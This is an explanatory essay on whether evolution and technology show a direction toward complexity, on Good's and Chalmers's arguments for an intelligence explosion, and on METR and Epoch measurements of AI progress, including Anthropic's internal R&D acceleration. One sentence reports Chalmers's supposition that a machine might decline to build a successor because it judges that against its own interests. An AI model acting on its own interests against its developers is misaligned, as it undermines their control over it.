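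The geneticist Michael Lynch raises a more fundamental objection in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), accusing the law's proposers and other outsiders of ignoring a century of evolutionary theory. In extracts reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), he compares bacteria with organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants. Organisms with nuclei have much more complicated machinery for making proteins, but it is no faster or more accurate than that of bacteria, and they grow more slowly.

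Lynch thinks much of this complexity arose because selection was too weak to prevent it. When a gene is accidentally copied, each copy may lose a different part of the original function, so the organism needs both. Selection tends to remove these harmful duplicates from large populations, but chance has more influence in small ones, where the duplicates can spread. Lynch concludes that complexity has grown in only a few lineages. The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne agrees with him on everything else but argues that most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors.

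Wong and colleagues could answer that useless duplicates don't count as functional information. But the law would then apply only to whatever selection favours, which may be simplicity. To still support a story in which bacteria lead to brains, it would have to imply that selection generally favours complexity, a claim Lynch disputes.

The argument has not changed Hazen and Wong's minds. According to Carnegie Science, their book *Time's Second Arrow* (2026) extends their case and contends that evolution is a universal phenomenon. Some biologists have also taken up the idea. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, published in March 2026, uses the law as evidence that life progresses towards greater integration and better information processing.

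### Gould's wall

Whether or not the proposed law holds, the maximum complexity of living things has risen. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described the largest steps as "major transitions", in which units that once reproduced separately became parts of a larger whole. Simple cells combined into complex cells, and single cells into animals and plants. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* notes that some biologists see in these steps a trend towards more levels of organisation, but only in some lineages. Biologists think multicellular life arose more than twenty times, so that step may be fairly easy. As far as anyone knows, complex cells arose only once, which is poor evidence for a general tendency towards them.

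In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained how the maximum complexity of life could rise even if nothing pushed it upward. Life began close to the lowest complexity it can have, so lineages could become more complex but could hardly become simpler and stay alive. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering at random between a wall and a gutter, who always ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks him on the other side.

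The table shows a simple version. Every lineage starts at level 0 and at each step has an equal chance of moving one level up or down. A lineage at level 0 can't move down, so it has an equal chance of moving up or staying there.

| Steps | Most common level | Average level | Level reached by about 1 lineage in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 7.5 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 79 | 330 |
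| 1,000,000 | 0 | 797 | 3,290 |

The average and top levels of complexity keep rising, although a lineage away from the wall is as likely to become simpler as more complex. Level 0 remains the most common, by a small margin. Someone who looked only at the most complex lineages would see steady progress and might invent a force to explain it.

The rise in the table also slows, because it takes a hundred times as many steps to get ten times as far. Even if the number of lineages kept doubling, the top level could rise by at most one per step. Gould's mechanism therefore explains growing complexity but not accelerating change, which would require the steps to become larger or more frequent.

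### Complexity by default

*Biology's First Law* (2010), by the biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon, argues that variety and complexity tend to increase even without a lower limit on complexity, unless selection or some other constraint prevents it. The book calls this the zero-force evolutionary law. Complexity here means only how much an organism's parts differ from one another, regardless of what the parts do.

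McShea and Brandon use the example of a new picket fence. The pickets start out alike, but over the years one loses its paint, another cracks, and they come to differ. Random mutations likewise make an animal's repeated parts, such as limbs or vertebrae, diverge. The old fence is more complex than the new one in the sense that its parts differ more, but it is a worse fence. So even if McShea and Brandon are right that complexity tends to rise, this doesn't imply a rise in ability or intelligence.

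Other biologists think selection plays the main role, because a division of labour among specialised parts can be useful. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* finds no consensus on these explanations and suggests that each may apply at a different scale.

### Does the minimum rise too?

McShea had earlier proposed ways to tell a driven trend from a passive one like the one Gould described. If something drives complexity upwards in every lineage, the minimum complexity should rise along with the maximum. If lineages merely spread out from a lower limit, the minimum should stay the same.

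The minimum complexity of life as a whole has not risen. Bacteria are still widespread, and some have become much simpler than their ancestors. *Carsonella*, which lives inside sap-sucking insects, has a genome of about 160,000 letters, compared with 4.6 million in the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. Wong and colleagues object that a bacterium looks simple only in isolation, since most live in communities that share food and divide tasks. But microbes already formed communities more than three billion years ago, so this doesn't show that the minimum has risen since.

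The test isn't decisive, because a few lineages might stay simple despite a weak drive, and the minimum could rise just because the simplest lineages died out. McShea therefore also compared ancestors with their descendants, preferably in groups well above the lower limit. If there is a drive, increases in complexity should outnumber decreases.

The results vary from group to group. McShea measured the backbones of mammals and found that increases in complexity were no more common than decreases. In 2008 Sarah Adamowicz and colleagues got a different result for crustaceans. They paired ancient groups with living relatives, and in at least ten of the twelve pairs the living relatives had more specialised limbs, which points to a driven trend. But they studied only free-living crustaceans, and one would expect the most simplification in parasites.

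Simpler descendants can also thrive. Tapeworms have lost their gut and most of their senses and do very well without them. *Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy* makes the same point about cave fish that have lost their eyes. They are unlikely to evolve the same eyes again, but they can still evolve other senses and new ways of feeding.

Ecosystems and societies can become simpler too. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* describes how a forest growing back after a fire becomes more complex until it runs short of a resource such as water, and then may become simpler. It also cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who argued that civilisations collapse when the burdens of additional complexity exceed its benefits.

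*Complexity and technological evolution* finds the evidence for an overall increase in complexity "scarce and inconclusive" even for technology, where one might expect a clear upward trend. It borrows some explanations from McShea for why people believe in an increase anyway. We may generalize from a few spectacular cases, such as the Moon landings, or assume that old devices are simple because they are unfamiliar. Technology may still have become more complex overall, but nobody has measured this well.

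### A direction without a goal

A process has a direction if its later states tend to differ from its earlier ones in a consistent way. It has a goal only if the end state helps to explain the steps towards it, as Teilhard believed of his Omega Point. The random walk in the table has a direction but no goal. So critics can't refute a long-term rise in complexity by rejecting teleology, and evidence for such a rise doesn't show that anything was meant to happen.

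The rise also doesn't show what will become more complex next. Someone studying the sea floor 600 million years ago could have learned that the most complex organisms were becoming more complex without being able to tell that one lineage would lead to fish and eventually to people. Similarly, the next increase could come from AI, human institutions or some other species, possibly after a long decline.

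We also can't infer from a long-term rise in complexity how fast it will increase this century. The fossil record shows only simple cells for roughly the first two billion years of life. Any law consistent with such a long delay is also consistent with nothing remarkable happening in the next hundred years, which is about a forty-millionth of the history of life.

Thermodynamics doesn't determine the speed of change either. Lineweaver (2025) points out in *Beyond the Second Law* that the second law requires entropy to increase, but not at an accelerating rate. He thinks Darwinian evolution tends to speed up entropy production because organisms find new ways of using energy, and he offers this hypothesis as an alternative to Gould's wall. But he adds that the available energy limits this tendency, so even his hypothesis allows for long slowdowns.

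Wong and colleagues name conditions that should speed up evolution, such as more varied components or stronger selection. A forecaster could try to measure those conditions in AI research, where companies already test many designs and keep the ones that perform best. Her forecast would then depend on those measurements rather than on whether complexity has increased elsewhere.

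## Does the argument from self-improving AI need a direction in history?

The best-known argument for an intelligence explosion contains no claim about where history is heading. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

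The first step is true by definition, since designing machines is one of those tasks. But Good did not show how much better each new machine would be, or how long it would take to design. He also gave no reason to think anyone will build the first one. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early, but people could need it and still fail to build it.

While discussing what meaning is for in the same paper, Good adds that "metaphysically we might consider that the function of evolution is the attainment of understanding", a remark that Teilhard could have written. The argument does not need this remark, because what machines can design does not depend on what evolution is for.

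### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument more carefully. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, each with the proviso "absent defeaters", which means roughly that nothing gets in the way:

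1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within centuries.

Chalmers gave human-level AI a better than even chance of arriving before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. He argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second argument uses the history of life only as an example of what physical processes can do. Even if intelligence arose by a fluke, the example would still show that it is possible, although a fluke might be hard to repeat. Chalmers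 acknowledges that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, and neither is brain simulation, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He thinks machine learning probably is extendible, because people can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

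His third premise depends on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After 49 generations, the machines are more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

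Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he finds the proportionality thesis plausible. His evidence is that Alan Turing, whose design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example concerns design ability rather than intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Thorstad is right on both points, and one success in the 1930s and 1940s cannot show how machines would fare dozens of generations later.

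A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest would each count. Chalmers does not include everything that could prevent a singularity, because his conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will come unless it doesn't. But he admits that some cases are unclear, such as a shortage of resources. If AI progress stalled for lack of chips, a defender could call the shortage a defeater and keep the argument intact. To make the argument testable, its defenders have to decide beforehand whether such a shortage counts as a defeater.

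Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines decide not to continue. His conclusion is a forecast conditional mainly on the absence of defeaters, and he does not estimate how likely they are.

### Three futures from one formula

Neither Good nor Chalmers calculated how quickly one improvement would follow another. A simple model can do this using r, the number of times AI software efficiency (how much work an AI system gets out of a given chip) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

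Suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the doubling before. But the chips can now run twice as many AI researchers, so the work goes twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

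The table starts with a first doubling of 12 months.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 2 years |
| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 12 months | 8 years |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 16 years |
| 10th | 16 days | 12 months | 512 years |
| First ten together | 40 months | 10 years | 1,023 years |

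Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With r at 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, so the growth is hyperbolic. With r at 1, growth is exponential, and with r at 0.5 it is linear, with efficiency rising by the same amount every month. In Sandberg's rule for knowledge that feeds its own growth, φ equals 2 − 1/r. AI systems do all the research in all three columns, so automating research is not enough to produce an explosion.

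The model is heavily simplified. It has no ceiling on efficiency, and r never changes. A thousand AI researchers working in parallel achieve exactly a thousand times as much as one, although in practice they would duplicate some work. They also never have to wait for an experiment to finish. The model starts on the day AI takes over all the research and doesn't estimate when that will happen. It measures the efficiency of software, and people may disagree about how much a thousandfold gain in efficiency would increase intelligence.

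### How large is r?

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that efficiency and effort (researchers and computing power combined) have each roughly tripled every year. That makes r about 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown.

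They also list other estimates of the growth in efficiency. The next table shows what r each would imply if effort tripled every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training in general | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
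| All stages, by another estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

These values cover all three futures in the model, from a thousandfold gain in about three years to the same gain in more than a millennium. Even modest errors in r near 1 matter, because the first ten doublings take a little over six years if r is 1.2 and almost 25 if it is 0.8. Estimates of effort add uncertainty too. If effort had only doubled each year, the middle row would give an r of 1.6.

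In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden combine r with estimates of factors that the simple model leaves out: how much AI would speed up research on the day it took over, how far software is from its limits, and how quickly extra parallel researchers become less useful. In a post summarising the paper, Davidson gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Both guesses assume that AI has already automated AI research.

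The first of those outcomes does not require r to be above 1. Suppose automation multiplies research effort by eight overnight, so that a doubling that used to take 12 months takes 1.5. Even with r at 0.5, the next two doublings would take 3 and 6 months. Software would make three years' worth of progress in ten and a half months before the slowdown became obvious, and people could easily mistake that period for the start of an explosion.

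### Ideas that get harder to find

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, and Thorstad both raise the objection of diminishing returns. Walsh, a computer scientist, points out that if each gain were half the last, a machine could improve itself infinitely often and still never become twice as intelligent. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and the ones left over are deeper and warier.

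Thorstad notes that a billion dollars of drug research, in constant prices, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law only because companies put far more labour and capital into research.

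These figures show that ideas in many fields get harder to find, but they don't show that r is below 1. An eighteenfold rise in effort is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same period, so r for chips was about 5. Each doubling took more work than the last, but not nearly twice as much. Chips would have improved faster and faster if they had done the research themselves and each doubling of transistors had doubled the research effort. But people did the research, so better chips didn't increase research effort in this way.

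This also weakens part of Thorstad's reply to Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used Moore's law to suggest that each further unit of machine capability might take less and less effort. Thorstad correctly objects that research effort was growing all along, and concludes that hardware gains became harder. But a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, for about eighteen times the effort, so the effort per unit gained, which is Bostrom's measure, fell. Thorstad's better point is that a chip with a million times as many transistors is not a million times as intelligent.

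So the choice of industry matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that in traditional industries, existing discoveries don't make new ones easier fast enough for growth to speed up by itself. They find the same in studies of software when they leave out the contribution of AI researchers, but how much those researchers add isn't settled.

### Waiting for chips

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing to train the final versions of its models and 90% for experiments. Better software can increase the number of AI researchers, but it doesn't add chips for their experiments.

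How much this slows the loop depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose doubling the number of AI researchers, with the same chips for experiments, raises total research effort by only 41%. The loop then accelerates only if r is above 2, instead of above 1. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra researchers soon add nothing. But if cleverer researchers can learn as much from a tenth of the experiments, scarce chips matter much less. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing to try to work out which case is closest to reality, but the results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

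More efficient software should also let researchers run experiments with less computing power, provided that results from small models carry over to large ones. The first two rows of the table of estimates give some reason to doubt that they do, because efficiency has improved faster for the largest models than for small ones. Many discoveries may therefore help only when companies also build bigger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they outgrow the available computing power. They also suggest a less discouraging explanation for the faster gains in large models. Companies have been expanding their computing every year, so their researchers had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for and find other methods.

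Things other than chips could also be bottlenecks. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of model training until the other parts limit further progress. For example, if a piece of code already uses half of what a chip can do, research can at most double its speed. AI can prolong the spurt only by improving the slow parts too.

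In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but that companies will get more loss and repetition as they add agents and computing power. He expects this kind of friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in retrospect, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5 in the simple model.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

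In the simple model, AI does all the research. At present people and AI systems do it together, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up now if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. If r is 1, it happens only if each doubling of software efficiency at least doubles research effort.

They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. They calculate that each point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15%. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, differ by one point.

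To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compounded gain of 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so they conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, although it seems to be strengthening.

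That conclusion is uncertain in both directions. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since the staff were judging their own productivity. The staff were also judging a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the one in the comparison. But the 15% threshold depends on r being 1. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough, without any change in AI's usefulness.

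An average over 16 points also hides any recent rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two members of the team, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation does provide a number that companies could measure, which is how much research effort each further point adds, and anyone who claims that the explosion has begun should be able to state it.

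The phrase "recursive self-improvement" tends to obscure this. According to METR, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and adds that this has not happened and is not inevitable. Such a system could exist with r at 0.5, in which case progress would slow down. Progress could also accelerate for a while when people still do part of the work.

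### Dogs, tipping points and chess ratings

One of Walsh's objections is that speed is not intelligence, because a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. That is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce superintelligence, but in Chalmers's argument speed matters only once machines can do research. If a program that already does a researcher's job is then sped up tenfold, it finishes ten years' thinking in one year, though it may still have to wait for its experiments.

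Walsh also doubts that human intelligence is a special point beyond which runaway growth begins. He is probably right, but the argument doesn't depend on human intelligence being special. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the threshold is the point where feedback becomes strong enough to amplify itself, whatever the system's level of intelligence. Human ability matters because people do much of the research now, so AI has to match them at it before it can replace them.

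One of the strongest objections, according to Walsh, is that being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself. Neural networks that recognised speech did not discover better neural networks as a result. People find it easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning, and IQ scores, before testers adjust them to keep the average at 100, have risen only slowly over a century. But people cannot rewrite or copy their brains, whereas engineers can change a program and run thousands of versions. AI research also consists of tasks such as writing code and choosing experiments, and companies now give many of these to AI systems. Walsh's distinction still applies to the tasks that AI does badly, so if AI writes excellent code but judges poorly which problems matter, people will still limit how fast research advances.

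Walsh adds that physical laws may limit intelligence, and that some problems are too hard for any computer. Thorstad argues that energy, money and the size of atoms also impose limits. Such limits rule out infinite growth, but not machines far more capable than people, whose smaller, slower brains are subject to the same laws. Writing in 2016, Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that it would lead to runaway self-improvement. Limits on resources could slow progress more than physical laws do, since power stations and chip factories take years to build.

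Thorstad's last specific objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither the rating nor the odds measures intelligence itself, but the comparison shows that a forecaster has to choose a measure with some practical meaning before calling growth fast or slow.

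Thorstad's underlying view is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The claim that fast growth will continue until machines exceed people in intelligence as much as people exceed mice is extraordinary, and nobody has evidence that r will stay above 1 for that long. The claim that AI research will speed up for a few doublings needs much less evidence. Current estimates of r lie on both sides of 1, so a short acceleration would be no more extraordinary than a slowdown.

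### Where a belief in progress can return

The argument requires no direction in history, but its defenders can assume one when they support its premises. Chalmers does this when discussing the second premise. "Given the way that computer technology always advances", he writes, it is natural to expect AI+ soon after AI. Popper would have objected that this treats a trend as a law. Chalmers doesn't need the remark, because his point about extendible methods gives a separate reason to accept the premise. But that reason holds only if the method that produces AI can still be improved at that point, and many methods in the history of AI have stopped improving early.

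Treating intelligence as a single quantity can have the same effect. Chalmers places mice, people and superintelligent machines on one scale, and Walsh, who rejects his conclusion, also describes a spectrum from cockroach through mouse to human. The order of existing animals is no evidence that higher levels exist or that the levels are evenly spaced, but picturing humans partway up a scale makes it seem that there is a next level for someone to reach. Both also recognise that the choice of scale matters, since growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale.

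To avoid the ladder, Chalmers restates the argument with two abilities. One, such as programming, helps create systems that are better at it. The other is something people care about, such as doing science. An explosion in the first brings an explosion in the second only if the two rise together, and he says how far they do is an open question. Cunningham and colleagues include the same gap in one of their models. AI could become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, while hardly improving at work that is harder to check. That would be an intelligence explosion by some measures, but not yet technological change too fast for people to control.

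The assumption that there is no ceiling is easier to overlook. Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest possible intelligence. This is a good reason to think greater intelligence is possible, but it doesn't establish how much greater. With r at 2 and a ceiling at a thousandfold gain, software efficiency in the model reaches the ceiling in 40 months and stops rising. Without a ceiling, it becomes infinite one month after that. No measurement supports that last month of growth, which depends entirely on the assumption that the formula still holds.

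Keeping r constant is the same kind of assumption. The estimates come from years in which people did most of the research and companies roughly tripled their inputs annually. Applying them to AI researchers on a fixed number of chips, over ten more doublings, extrapolates well beyond the data. That may be reasonable for the first doubling or two, but after that a forecaster has to explain why the returns to research should stay the same.

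Even a constant r above 1 would describe only what machines could do. Chalmers expects ever more intelligent systems "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". He accepts that people might forbid the next step, or that a machine might conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests. His account requires someone to want each new machine and have the means to build it, whereas in Kurzweil's, evolution continues the process regardless of such decisions.

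## What do measurements of AI progress support?

Estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold between an explosion and a slowdown, so they don't settle whether AI progress will speed itself up. Researchers also measure the progress directly, mostly by tracking the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, a combined score from many tests, or the share of AI research that AI systems do. In November 2026, METR used test scores and evidence of how much AI helps with the research to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as a year earlier.

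### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in 2025 because of a problem with ordinary tests, which Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. AI systems soon get almost everything right on a new test, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores they cannot compare with the old ones. METR put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by finding out how long each takes a human expert. The easiest are single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, and some of the hardest are research problems that can take an expert eight hours.

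METR then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. With h at one hour and b at 1, the system succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour time horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system works for an hour, or that it can be trusted with tasks that take a person an hour.

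Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on the period.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019, original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| From 2019, revised tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

METR published the revised figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. A correction in March lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%, so the fastest rate in the table is probably a little too high. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of just over four months, using an 80% success rate.

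Any forecast depends heavily on the period used to measure the growth rate. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Reaching 160 hours, a working month, takes a little under four more doublings. That would take until January 2027 at the fastest rate in the table and until February 2028 at the rate since 2019 on the revised tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, gives a reason to expect the slower rate to return. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and they cannot keep doing so once it takes up a sizable share of their computing.

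METR's tasks became too short to measure progress reliably before anyone could tell which rate would hold. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure Claude Mythos, Anthropic's next major model. METR estimated the task length at which an early version fails half the time as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating that length requires plenty of tasks that the system fails, and METR had too few long ones.

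### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI uses a statistical model that treats each test as having a difficulty, D, and each AI system as having a capability, C:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a measures how sharply scores on a test rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these values together. It can compare two systems scored on different tests by using other systems scored on both, so the index can continue after individual tests become too easy to distinguish new systems.

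Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a system at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by 14 or 15 points a year, almost twice the earlier pace.

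### One trend, three shapes

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 214, about six doublings, and the index rose by 24 points, or about four points per doubling. The next table simplifies those years. Each step doubles the time horizon, adds four points to the index, and triples the odds of a correct answer on some fixed test.

| Step | Time horizon | Index | Score on the fixed test |
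|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 126 | 10% |
| 1 | 8 minutes | 130 | 25% |
| 2 | 16 minutes | 134 | 50% |
| 3 | 32 minutes | 138 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 minutes | 142 | 90% |
| 5 | 128 minutes | 146 | 96% |
| 6 | 256 minutes | 150 | 99% |

The same progress appears to accelerate rapidly when measured by task length, rise in a straight line on the index, and slow toward a stop on the fixed test. None of the three columns is wrong, because the shape of the curve depends on the scale, as it does with chess ratings.

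Runaway progress is especially hard to detect with a score that can't exceed 100%. If progress doubled in speed after step 4, the next score would be 99% instead of 96%, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. If capability became infinite, the score would stay at 100%.

Time horizons can mislead in the opposite direction. A system that could do at least half of the tasks at every length would have an infinite time horizon, even though its abilities were finite. So a time horizon that rises rapidly towards infinity would not by itself be evidence of a singularity.

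### How much of the research does AI do?

Neither measure shows what is causing the progress. To investigate this, AI companies measure how much of their own work AI does. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

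The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as the work. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software in May, but an AI system can write most of the code while people make most of the decisions. A share also has the same defect as a test score, because it cannot exceed 100%. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. After that, the share could not show whether research was speeding up or slowing down.

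Output is harder to cap but also harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding assistants alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher achieves. Under a standard economic formula, if coding accounts for a third of the work and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles total output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which may overstate the gain if AI writes longer code for the same job. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

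Employees' own estimates are higher still. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double their estimate from a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and question framing.

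Even an accurate answer of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and some of the ideas turn out to be bad.

### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

METR needed access to a company's internal information to find out how fast the models were improving. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa's *Twice as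 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that the team neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Well-specified tasks are those whose results a computer can grade, such as writing a program that has to pass certain checks.

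The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes three internal models that finished training between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out that without them, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed.

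The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. This is the problem of scale again, because deciding how much harder one task is than another stretches some parts of the index and squeezes others, which can make the same recent progress look steeper or flatter.

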